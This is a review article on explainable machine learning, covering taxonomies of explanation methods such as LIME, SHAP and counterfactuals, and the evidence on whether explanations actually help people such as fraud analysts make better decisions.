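# Do explanations of machine-learning models help people with real tasks? The taxonomies and the evidence

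## What explanation taxonomies sort and what a test of usefulness measures

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to make machine-learning models understandable to people. These models learn their rules from past examples, and the most accurate ones often combine so many variables that even experts cannot trace how an input leads to an output. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea to 1958 and the abbreviation to 2004. The term became popular after the American defence research agency DARPA published a paper on the subject, and the European Union's data-protection regulation of 2018 gave companies another reason to care.

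Researchers have produced many methods for explaining machine-learning models. They have also produced explanation taxonomies, which sort these methods into classes, for instance by how they work or what they output. Schwalbe and Finzel drew on more than 50 earlier surveys for their taxonomy, which they intend partly to help practitioners choose a method for a particular use. Practitioners will also want to know whether the chosen method helps with the downstream task, meaning the job a user does with the model's help, such as stopping a fraudulent payment. Researchers have tested this far less often than they have sorted methods.

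### One payment and three explanations of its score

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online merchant screens card payments. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, gives each payment a fraud-risk score between 0 and 1000. The merchant's system approves payments that score under 500 and rejects those above 617. Human analysts review the rest. An analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the card's history, then approves the payment, rejects it or passes it to a senior colleague.

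A hypothetical payment in that band is $420 for headphones, with a score of 560. The analyst sees the score but not the reason for it. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, names three types of explanation as the most common in decision support, and any of them could appear on the analyst's screen.

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. For the headphones, it might start with the average score for all payments, 310. It might then add 130 because the shipping address differs from the billing address, 90 because the internet connection is in another country, and 60 because the card is new to this shop, and subtract 30 because the customer account is three years old. The total is 560.

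A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction: "If the shipping address had matched the billing address, the score would have been 455." At 455, the payment would have gone through without review. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed the idea, gives the example of an applicant who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. A prediction usually has several counterfactuals, and the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some facts about a person cannot change. Wachter and colleagues had in mind the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or do better next time. A fraud analyst, however, cannot change the shipping address and learns only how much the score depends on it.

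An example-based explanation consists of similar cases from the data. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) describe a tool they built for a Dutch bank. It retrieves the past transactions most like the one under review and plots them as points, with more similar transactions closer and a colour showing whether each turned out to be fraud. If seven of the ten payments nearest to the headphones purchase were legitimate, the analyst has a reason to doubt the alert. Which payments are nearest depends on how similarity is measured. Two transactions may match in everything but the amount, and the model may still treat them quite differently if it splits on amount first, so Weerts and colleagues also tried measuring similarity by feature attributions. Their display shows the analyst how comparable payments turned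 out, which the attribution and the counterfactual do not.

### The usual axes, and where LIME and SHAP fall

Most taxonomies share a few axes. One separates built-in from post-hoc explanations. A decision tree can be its own explanation, because a person can follow its branches from the payment to the score, but Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) add in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that this requires a small tree with familiar criteria. A forest of many trees is too large to follow, so it needs a post-hoc explanation, which is computed for a model that has already been trained. Another axis is portability. Model-specific methods use the internals of one family of models, while model-agnostic methods only need to feed in inputs and read the outputs. A third axis is scope. A local explanation covers one prediction (why did this payment score 560?), while a global explanation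 covers the whole model (what drives fraud scores in general?). Taxonomies also sort explanations by the form of their output, which separates attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of two post-hoc methods that recur throughout the experiments. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by switching off some of its features, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in this sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between g and the real model f in the neighbourhood defined by π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. A smaller L means a more faithful explanation, one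 that more accurately reflects what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. SHAP begins with the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time and records how the expected output moves at each step. The order of revealing can matter, so SHAP averages each feature's step over all possible orders. The contributions then add up exactly to the prediction:

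f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

For the headphones, this is 560 = 310 + 130 + 90 + 60 − 30. The averaging also explains why the attribution can give the address mismatch 130 points although correcting the address lowers the score by only 105, because the counterfactual changes that one fact and leaves the others alone. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the credit adds up exactly, gives nothing to missing features, and never lowers a feature's share when the model changes to depend on it more. LIME's standard settings do not guarantee these three properties.

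Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation, so in practice people use approximations such as Kernel SHAP, which works for any model. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes Tree SHAP as a later extension for models made of decision trees.

| Explanation | Built-in or post-hoc | Works for | Scope | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree, read directly | Built-in | Itself only | Whole model | Rules |
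| LIME | Post-hoc | Any model | One prediction | Feature weights |
| Kernel SHAP | Post-hoc | Any model | One prediction | Feature contributions |
| Tree SHAP | Post-hoc | Tree-based models | One prediction | Feature contributions |
| Counterfactual | Post-hoc | Any model | One prediction | A changed input |
| Similar past payments | Post-hoc | Any model | One prediction | Past cases with outcomes |

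The boundaries between categories are less sharp than a table suggests. Weerts and colleagues average the size of SHAP contributions over a whole dataset, which turns a local method into a global one. Haag classifies example-based explanations as global interpretation, even though the bank's display concerns a single alert.

A merchant could place every available method in this table and still not know which one would help its analysts stop more fraud. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggested deriving the categories from results instead. They imagined a matrix with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell records how well people performed that task with that method. Statistical analysis of the matrix might then show which properties of tasks and methods matter. Their guesses included the user's expertise and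 the time available, neither of which is a property of an explanation method. The matrix would be hard to fill because each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted the ways of testing explanations, according to who takes part and what they do.

Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations by a formula, without people, so it needs no ethics approval. For the headphones payment, a researcher could measure how closely LIME's weighted sum tracks the random forest on similar payments. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation suits cases where a method is still immature, where experiments on people would be unethical, and above all where earlier human studies have validated the formula. A good score shows that an explanation has the property the formula measures, such as faithfulness or brevity, but it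 doesn't show that the property helps an analyst.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people doing a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for the real one. Researchers can recruit members of the public, who are cheaper and more numerous than experts. A common proxy task is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. For example, participants might see the details of the headphone payment with its attributions and guess whether the model scored it above 500. Other designs ask them to pick the better of two explanations, or to work out which changes to the input would change the output. Such experiments are good at isolating general factors, such as which kinds of explanation people can absorb under severe time pressure. But a working analyst can already see the score and never needs to guess it, so Amarasinghe and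 colleagues doubt that skill at forward simulation is either necessary or sufficient for making better decisions.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the intended users doing the intended task. For example, fraud analysts review payments while a researcher measures how many errors they make, what those errors cost and how long the decisions take. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shortened version of the task if experts perform it. This level is the most expensive because experts' time is scarce and a badly designed experiment wastes it. It is also the only level that measures what the merchant wants, although a result from fraud review may not apply in a hospital.

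They recommend choosing the level of evaluation that matches the claim. A formula is enough to show that a method makes explanations sparser, but a claim that explanations help fraud analysts has to be tested with fraud analysts.

### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Even an experiment with real analysts and real payments can fail to measure whether explanations help if it makes the wrong comparison. An explanation nearly always comes with a prediction, which may be useful by itself. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, therefore set out a test with three conditions. Analysts work from the transaction data alone, from the data and the model's score, or from the data, the score and an explanation. The incremental effect of the explanation is the difference in task performance between the last two conditions, since analysts see the model's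 prediction in both.

Two invented experiments show what goes wrong without the middle condition. The figures are percentages of correct decisions.

| | Analyst alone | With score | With score and explanation | Gain over working alone | Incremental effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant A | 70 | 78 | 79 | +9 | +1 |
| Merchant B | 70 | 82 | 79 | +9 | −3 |

At each merchant, analysts who had both the score and the explanation gained nine points over unaided analysts. At merchant A, the score accounts for eight of those points. At merchant B, the explanation did harm, and analysts would have done better with the score alone. A researcher who compared only unaided analysts with those who had both might well credit the gain to the explanations. The nine-point figure is useful to a merchant deciding whether to install the whole system, but not to one that already shows its analysts the score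 and is deciding whether to add explanations.

Some published experiments compare people who have a model and its explanations only with people who have neither. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe one by Lundberg and others, in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that the system helped, but no evidence that the explanations did, because nobody worked with the model's prediction alone. Reviewers who pool experiments must also choose which groups to compare. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) distinguished unaided, AI-assisted and XAI-assisted performance in their meta-analysis, and Haag ran separate analyses against unaided people and against people who had only the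 prediction.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the causal effect of providing it to the people who decide. The difference between two conditions measures this effect only if the model, the mix of payments and the skill of the analysts are comparable in both. Even then, a real effect may come from the mere presence of an explanation, if a box of reasons makes people slow down whatever it contains. An experimenter can check for this by adding a condition with a placebo explanation, which is random or irrelevant.

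### Over-reliance

Average accuracy can also hide a change in how people use a model. Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong advice. To measure it, researchers separate the decisions where the model was right from those where it was wrong, then count how often people followed its advice in each group.

Suppose that merchant A's system turns each score into a recommendation to approve or reject, and that the recommendation is right for 80 payments out of 100. Analysts who see only the score follow 85% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, which gives 68 + 10 = 78 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones, which gives 76 + 3 = 79. The incremental effect is the one point in the table. But over-reliance rises from 50% to 85%, so the analysts catch three of the model's 20 mistakes instead of ten. If missed fraud costs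 the merchant more than a blocked sale, and the seven additional mistakes they miss are mostly fraud, the explanations could lose the merchant money despite the gain in accuracy.

Another benchmark is the model working by itself. At 79 correct decisions, the analysts are still one short of what the merchant would get by following every recommendation. In the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), however, 24 of the 80 participants who saw only an AI prediction were more accurate than the AI. An exploratory analysis found a similar share among participants who also read a neutral explanation, and a lower share among those whose explanations were designed to persuade.

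## How many taxonomies there are and how many papers test explanations on people

Researchers have written so many taxonomies of explanation methods that others have begun to review them. When writing *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) knew of six papers from 2021 alone that presented a taxonomy. The review covers eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, but Speith chose them as representative examples without a systematic search, so eleven is not the total.

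Schwalbe and Finzel merged more than 50 surveys, and they cite two earlier reviews of surveys. Vilone and Longo reviewed 53 survey articles in 2020, and Chatzimparmpas and colleagues reviewed 18 surveys on visual explanation. Adding these figures would not give a count of taxonomies, because the same survey may appear in more than one review, and Schwalbe and Finzel note that several of the 53 contain no structured taxonomy.

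Speith attributes the growing number of taxonomies to the growing number of XAI methods. Several hundred papers on XAI were appearing each year, too many for newcomers or even specialists to follow, and taxonomies were meant to give an overview. But the taxonomies use different categories, so newcomers now have to make sense of those too.

### Four ways to sort the same methods

The eleven papers build their taxonomies in four ways, and each way has a different audience.

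| Approach | Papers | Sorts methods by | Audience, in Speith's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | 1 | How the method gets information out of the model | People who develop new methods |
| Result-based | 1 | What the method produces | People choosing a method for an application |
| Conceptual | 5 | Several separate dimensions, such as scope and portability | People who want a solid overview, including those who work across disciplines |
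| Mixed | 4 | A blend of the other three | Newcomers |

A functioning-based taxonomy groups LIME with methods that work by altering the input. A method that uses a neural network's gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input, belongs to a different class because it relies on the model's internal structure. But both methods may give a fraud analyst a list of features with weights, so a result-based taxonomy puts them in the same class. It has separate classes for methods that return similar cases and for those that return a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that imitates the original.

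Speith assumes that developers usually have a good idea of what kind of explanation their users need, and so recommends result-based taxonomies for choosing a method. The merchant with the $420 headphones payment may not know what kind its users need until it runs an experiment.

The conceptual approach is based on the axes described earlier: built-in or post-hoc, portability and scope. Authors can add further dimensions. Vilone and Longo added the format of the output because they think numbers suit experts better than laypeople. Sokol and Flach list more than 30 dimensions, too many to give the reader the overview a taxonomy should provide. Langer and colleagues tie some dimensions to particular audiences. They expect local explanations to matter more to people affected by a decision, who want to know whether it discriminated against them, than to regulators who want to reduce discrimination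 in general. This is plausible, but Speith presents it as a belief and cites no experiment for it.

Mixed taxonomies first separate built-in from post-hoc explanations and model-agnostic from model-specific ones, then list four categories side by side: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith thinks mixed taxonomies suit newcomers because the papers that use them cover many methods, but also advises readers to treat them with caution. The four categories look mutually exclusive, but LIME could plausibly go into all of them, and newcomers are the readers least likely to notice the overlap.

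The taxonomies also disagree about individual methods. LIME is a "surrogate model" in one paper, an "explanation by simplification" in another and a feature-importance method in a third. All three labels are defensible, since the first two mean the same thing and the third describes what the surrogate produces. Counterfactual explanations are harder to place. Belle and Papantonis class them as local explanations, while McDermid and colleagues class them as example-based. The second scheme puts a counterfactual such as "if the shipping address had matched" in the same class as a display of past payments, although the two give an analyst quite different information. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both attribute a neural network's output to its inputs. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based, while Samek and Müller do the reverse.

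### Whether a taxonomy helps anyone choose

Speith reports no experiment in which people used a taxonomy to choose a method. The review ends by proposing a combined taxonomy, a searchable database of methods, and a decision tree whose questions would lead a developer to a suitable type of explanation. Speith also acknowledges that a taxonomy without classified methods is a theoretical artefact whose practical use "remains to be seen".

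Schwalbe and Finzel classified more than 50 methods and offer this as evidence that their taxonomy is applicable in practice. It is evidence that the categories can accommodate existing methods, but their list of contributions includes no test of whether a practitioner who consults the taxonomy makes a better choice.

To test whether a taxonomy leads people to useful explanations, researchers could give one group of data scientists the taxonomy and another group only the documentation of the methods. Both groups would choose an explanation for fraud review, and the researchers would measure how well analysts decide with each choice. This last step would take the most work, because the researchers would need an application-grounded evaluation of every chosen method to know which explanations are useful and whether the taxonomy led people to them.

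In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had picked their explanation method. The most common answer was that it was easy to implement or well documented.

### How Suh and colleagues arrived at 0.7%

Several groups have counted how often XAI papers test explanations on people. The largest count comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian for three months to design two searches of Scopus, a database of research literature that also covers preprints.

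Suh and colleagues first searched for XAI papers in general. They looked for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" within one word of "AI" or "machine learning". After excluding review articles and papers not in English, they had 18,254 papers.

The second search narrowed these down to papers that might contain a human test by also requiring the title or abstract to include "human", "user" or a similar word shortly before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers. Three people with a background in XAI scored each one 1 if it included any human experiment on the proposed method and 0 if it did not. They set aside 16 papers as off topic, gave 109 a 0 and gave 128 a 1. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

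Some of the 109 papers without a human test gave a reason. They argued that the method was explainable by design and needed no test, or treated training the model on data from people as sufficient. Others compared the explanations with labels that people had written earlier. Some developed their models with help from domain experts but never checked whether those experts, or any others, understood the result.

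Not all of the 128 papers with a test contain good evidence. Thirteen do not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to judge tools intended for pilots, doctors or security experts, and some relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues also found many evaluations that only asked participants whether the method was explainable, or asked them to choose between it and an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. A fraud analyst could call a method explainable and still approve as many fraudulent payments as before.

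### Why 0.7% is probably too low

The second search has a serious gap. Its terms do not include "study", so it does not match "user study", a standard name for this kind of research. It also depends on word order, matching "user evaluation" but not "evaluation with users". For example, the first search would find a paper with this invented abstract, but the second would miss it: "In a user study with 40 fraud analysts, explainable AI reduced the time needed to review a payment." Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers from the second search, so they would count this paper among the 99.3% with no human test.

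Other reviews suggest that Suh and colleagues missed many papers this way. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) included "user study" and "user survey" in its search terms and found 220 papers with XAI user studies from 2012 to July 2022. Suh and colleagues counted only 128, although they describe their count as covering the last decade and published it almost three years later. The annual number of papers in the 2023 review was also rising, from one in 2017 to 19 in 2019 and 84 in 2021.

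*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers only saliency maps, heat maps of the parts of an image that mattered most for a prediction. It found 68 user studies in 52 publications. If the whole field had only 128 papers with human tests, saliency maps would account for about 40% of them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) identified 97 core papers with human evaluations from just five years.

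Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed the largest collection, 607 papers with user studies, for *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers from Scopus, the share with a human test would be 3.3% instead of 0.7%. The 3.3% is rough because the two groups collected their papers separately and nobody has checked how much the collections overlap.

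Suh and colleagues anticipated that their search might be wrong, and pointed out that even a tenfold error would raise the share of papers with human tests to only 7%. The 0.7% figure is not safe to quote, but this is a fair defence of their main point, because a much better search of the same literature could still find human tests in only a small minority of papers.

### Higher shares at the conferences

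Moshkovitz and colleagues took a narrower sample and examined the contents of each paper. They searched the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR in 2024 and 2025) for abstracts with words such as "explainable" or "interpretability". A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each paper was primarily about explaining machine-learning models. For each of the 617 papers that passed, the model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what the authors claimed to have done.

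According to these answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Tests of faithfulness, which don't need people, appeared in 56% of the papers, and user studies in 11%. The share with user studies ranged only from 9% at ICML 2024 to 11% at NeurIPS 2023. In a smaller check of 2025 papers, user studies were more common, appearing in 19% of papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and 20% of papers from ACL, a language-processing conference.

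The 11% depends on how accurately the language model read the papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked a random sample of 25 of its answers by answering the same questions themselves, and agreed with 22 (88%). The sample was small and spread over all 20 questions, so it can contain very few answers about user studies. Errors matter more when counting something rare. If the model found every real user study but also answered yes for 5% of the papers without one, the true share would be about 6%. The model may equally have missed some user studies.

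Even so, 11% of 617 is about 65 papers, so three conferences produced half as many in about two years as Suh and colleagues counted in the whole field. The two samples overlap only partly. For example, a paper on "interpretable neural networks" could be among the 617 but not the 18,254, because the Scopus search required "AI" or "machine learning" next to "interpretable".

Suh and colleagues recount three smaller, earlier surveys that also found a shortage of human tests. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg looked at 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and found no empirical tests. Wells and Bednarz reviewed 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and found that 17 had no user testing. In a 2023 review, Nauta and colleagues surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone, typically a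 few explanations that looked convincing, and one in five involved users.

The drop from Nauta and colleagues' one in five to the 11% at recent conferences could come from the choice of papers just as well as from a real decline. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample, only 18% of papers were mainly about feature attributions such as LIME and SHAP. Another 31% were about concept-based explanations, which describe a model's behaviour in terms of ideas such as "stripes", and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network. Much of that work is for researchers who study models, not for end users such as fraud analysts.

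### Which papers should have had a test

These shares range from 0% to 54%, and most of the spread comes from what each group divided by.

| Count | Papers examined | With a test on people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues: one workshop | 23 | 0 | 0% |
| Wells and Bednarz: reinforcement learning | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues: leading AI conferences | 300 | about 60 | about 20% |
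| Suh and colleagues: all XAI papers found | 18,254 | 128 | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues: on-topic papers with human-evaluation terms | 237 | 128 | 54% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues: three machine-learning conferences | 617 | about 65 | 11% |

Many of the 18,254 papers did not need a user study. Some researchers use an explanation method to make a discovery, such as which measurements predict a disease, and other scientists can check the discovery directly. Suh and colleagues accept that such papers should perhaps not count, though they expect them to be a small minority. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim, a proof about how to compute Shapley values faster would not need a user study either, because it makes no claim about people.

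A fairer denominator would therefore contain only papers that claim to help someone. Suh and colleagues use the label "claims about humans" for the papers from their second search, 54% of which had a human test after off-topic papers were removed. But that search selected papers with phrases such as "user evaluation" in their titles or abstracts, and authors who ran a user evaluation are the most likely to mention one. Authors who claimed that their explanations help doctors but never tested this would seldom have used those phrases. So 54% is probably too high for papers that make claims about people, just as 0.7% is too low for the field.

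Moshkovitz and colleagues' data give a better estimate. About 76% of the papers in their data claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact of explainability in experiments, and 11% claimed a user study. Even if every user study was in a paper that claimed an impact, at most 14% of those papers tested it on people. Not all of the others needed to, because the question counted improvements in the model's own performance as an impact, which researchers can measure without users. Still, authors at these conferences usually demonstrate the benefits of explanations without having anyone use them.

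### Tests with the intended users

None of these counts separates out application-grounded evaluation. Suh and colleagues gave a paper a 1 for any human experiment, and Moshkovitz and colleagues asked only whether a paper had a user study with real humans. Both would count a study in which students guess a model's output the same as one in which fraud analysts review real payments. The number of application-grounded tests must be smaller than the totals, but we can't tell from them how much smaller.

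Pičulin and colleagues come closest to an answer, because they assessed the quality of the user studies as well as counting them. They found weaknesses in most of the 607 papers, such as no baseline, no placebo explanations, and little resemblance to real users and settings. A study needs a suitable baseline to measure the effect of adding an explanation, and its results may not carry over to the job if the users and settings are unrealistic.

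In about half of the publications covered by *How explainable AI affects human performance*, the user study was added to evaluate a technical innovation. Researchers promoting a new method have a reason to pick a task that suits it. This doesn't make their results wrong, but it makes independent replications more valuable.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) applied a stricter condition than the other counts. It included only user studies with a working AI model and excluded those that simulated one, since a mock-up can hide the limitations of real models and explanation methods. The first round of screening removed 6,880 papers and left 1,346 candidates for a full reading, including doubtful cases. Even a study with a working model may not be application-grounded, because such a test has other requirements.

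## Whether simple stand-in tasks and user ratings predict real usefulness

Researchers often give people a proxy task, such as predicting the model's output (forward simulation), or ask them how helpful an explanation seems, instead of measuring their decisions. These results are evidence of usefulness only if explanations that do well on such tests also lead to better decisions.

### Plates of food and two kinds of explanation

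In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same explanations in a proxy task and a decision task. Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and the researchers had it give the wrong answer for a quarter of the plates.

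The AI's explanation was either photographs of four plates it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The list could be wrong. For one plate, the AI listed avocado and bacon instead of apples and beets. Participants who received explanations saw each kind for half of the plates.

In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the plates for themselves. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

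| Measure | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Decision task: examples | Decision task: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's answers preferred the examples, while people who had to make the decisions themselves preferred the ingredients. Most of the second group (68%) also found the ingredients more helpful, yet they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the ingredients than with the examples. A designer who used their ratings to choose an explanation would have picked the one that led to more over-reliance on the AI.

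A designer could not have told from accuracy on the proxy task which explanation was better at exposing the AI's mistakes, because participants predicted the AI's output correctly 64% of the time with either one. But this is weaker evidence against proxy tasks than the reversal in the ratings, because overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly between the two explanations either. Accuracy on the proxy task failed to reflect only the difference in how participants did when the AI was wrong. The ratings from the proxy task did favour the explanation that was better at exposing mistakes, though one comparison can't show whether that was luck.

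Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict what the AI will do, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the examples, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely.

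The decision task also measures how much explanations add to recommendations. Accuracy was 46% for people working alone, 68% with recommendations, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. The gain from adding explanations is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test seems to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. People would have reached 75%, slightly more than they did with explanations, by accepting every recommendation.

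### Ratings and simulation accuracy

Even if ratings don't predict decisions, they might show which explanations help people understand a model. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The students received one of five explanations: LIME, a set of rules, a similar known case, a series of edits that would flip the prediction, or all four combined.

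In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The new cases came without explanations, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability and would reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations, although a second look at the examples might also have helped. They also ran a counterfactual simulation test, in which students saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version.

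With the two tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average baseline of about 71%. None of the other nine combinations of method and dataset showed a clear gain. With the datasets combined, showing people similar cases raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, but no method clearly improved forward simulation. Two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. The margins of error were mostly around nine or ten points, so some of the other methods may have helped without the experiment detecting it.

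Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system reached its answer. For film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for the income data was similar. These ranges don't rule out a modest link between ratings and accuracy. On the income data, LIME had the highest rating and the largest gain in accuracy, but the combined explanation was rated almost as highly and improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

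Hase and Bansal compared user ratings with performance on a stand-in task. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) compared ratings with people's decisions to accept or reject a computer's alignment of two- and three-dimensional images. Accuracy was 71% with the AI's prediction alone and 68% with an explanation added, but participants rated the version with the explanation higher for trust and helpfulness.

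### Apartment prices

An explanation could also succeed on the proxy task without improving decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found this in preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Four groups had help from a model that calculated a weighted sum of either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and a fifth group had no model. Participants with a model either saw its weights or saw only its output. All four versions gave the same predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in behaviour between these four groups had to come from the presentation. These participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate.

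People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The test also included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not see them. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

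In a third experiment, 999 people wrote down their own estimates before they encountered the model, and seeing the weights no longer affected how they handled the unusual apartments. The fourth, with 800 people, tested whether the weights distracted people from the apartment. Without a warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. When a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant. The harm from transparency therefore depended on the procedure, but transparency did not make people better at correcting the model's mistakes in any of the four experiments.

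These participants were laypeople and the model was simple enough to display in full, so the results may not carry over to experts using post-hoc explanations.

### Why predicting the model is a different skill

When people make a yes-or-no decision with a recommendation in front of them, their accuracy depends on three numbers:

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × s

Here a is the share of cases where the model is right, r is how often people follow it when it is right, and s is how often they overrule it when it is wrong. For the plates of food, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74 with the examples and 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.73 with the ingredients. Skill at predicting the model is not in the formula, so it can improve decisions only if it raises r or s.

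Being able to predict a model's output is not enough to make a good decision. A fraud analyst who can predict that the headphones payment will score 560 still doesn't know whether the payment is fraudulent. An analyst who applied the model's method exactly would predict every score correctly but would also repeat the model's mistakes. For example, to predict the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment, a person has to add $350,000 for each bathroom, which is the error they should be correcting.

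Being able to predict a model's output is not necessary for a good decision either. An analyst who sees the score and knows that the buyer often sends gifts to relatives can approve the payment without being able to reproduce the model's calculation. In the apartment experiments, people who did not see the weights expected the model to allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. They understood the model less well than people who saw the weights, but their own estimates were closer to a sensible price.

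### What proxy tasks are good for

Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments take time and money and may slow the development of new methods. How much a proxy task saves depends on the intended users. In the task with plates of food, participants earned $2 for predicting the AI's decisions and $5 for making decisions, a small difference for a researcher's budget. A proxy task saves much more when it allows researchers to recruit members of the public instead of doctors or fraud analysts.

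Proxy tasks are also easier to repeat. Researchers can simulate the model, decide in advance which mistakes it makes, and give every participant the same cases. Other groups can then rerun the experiment without access to a company's data or staff.

The strongest claim for proxy tasks is that they can rule out methods that don't work. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call the ability to predict an AI's decisions "a minimal requirement" and think an explanation that can't provide it in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a reason for this, arguing that users benefit from explanations mainly by learning how a model behaves on similar inputs.

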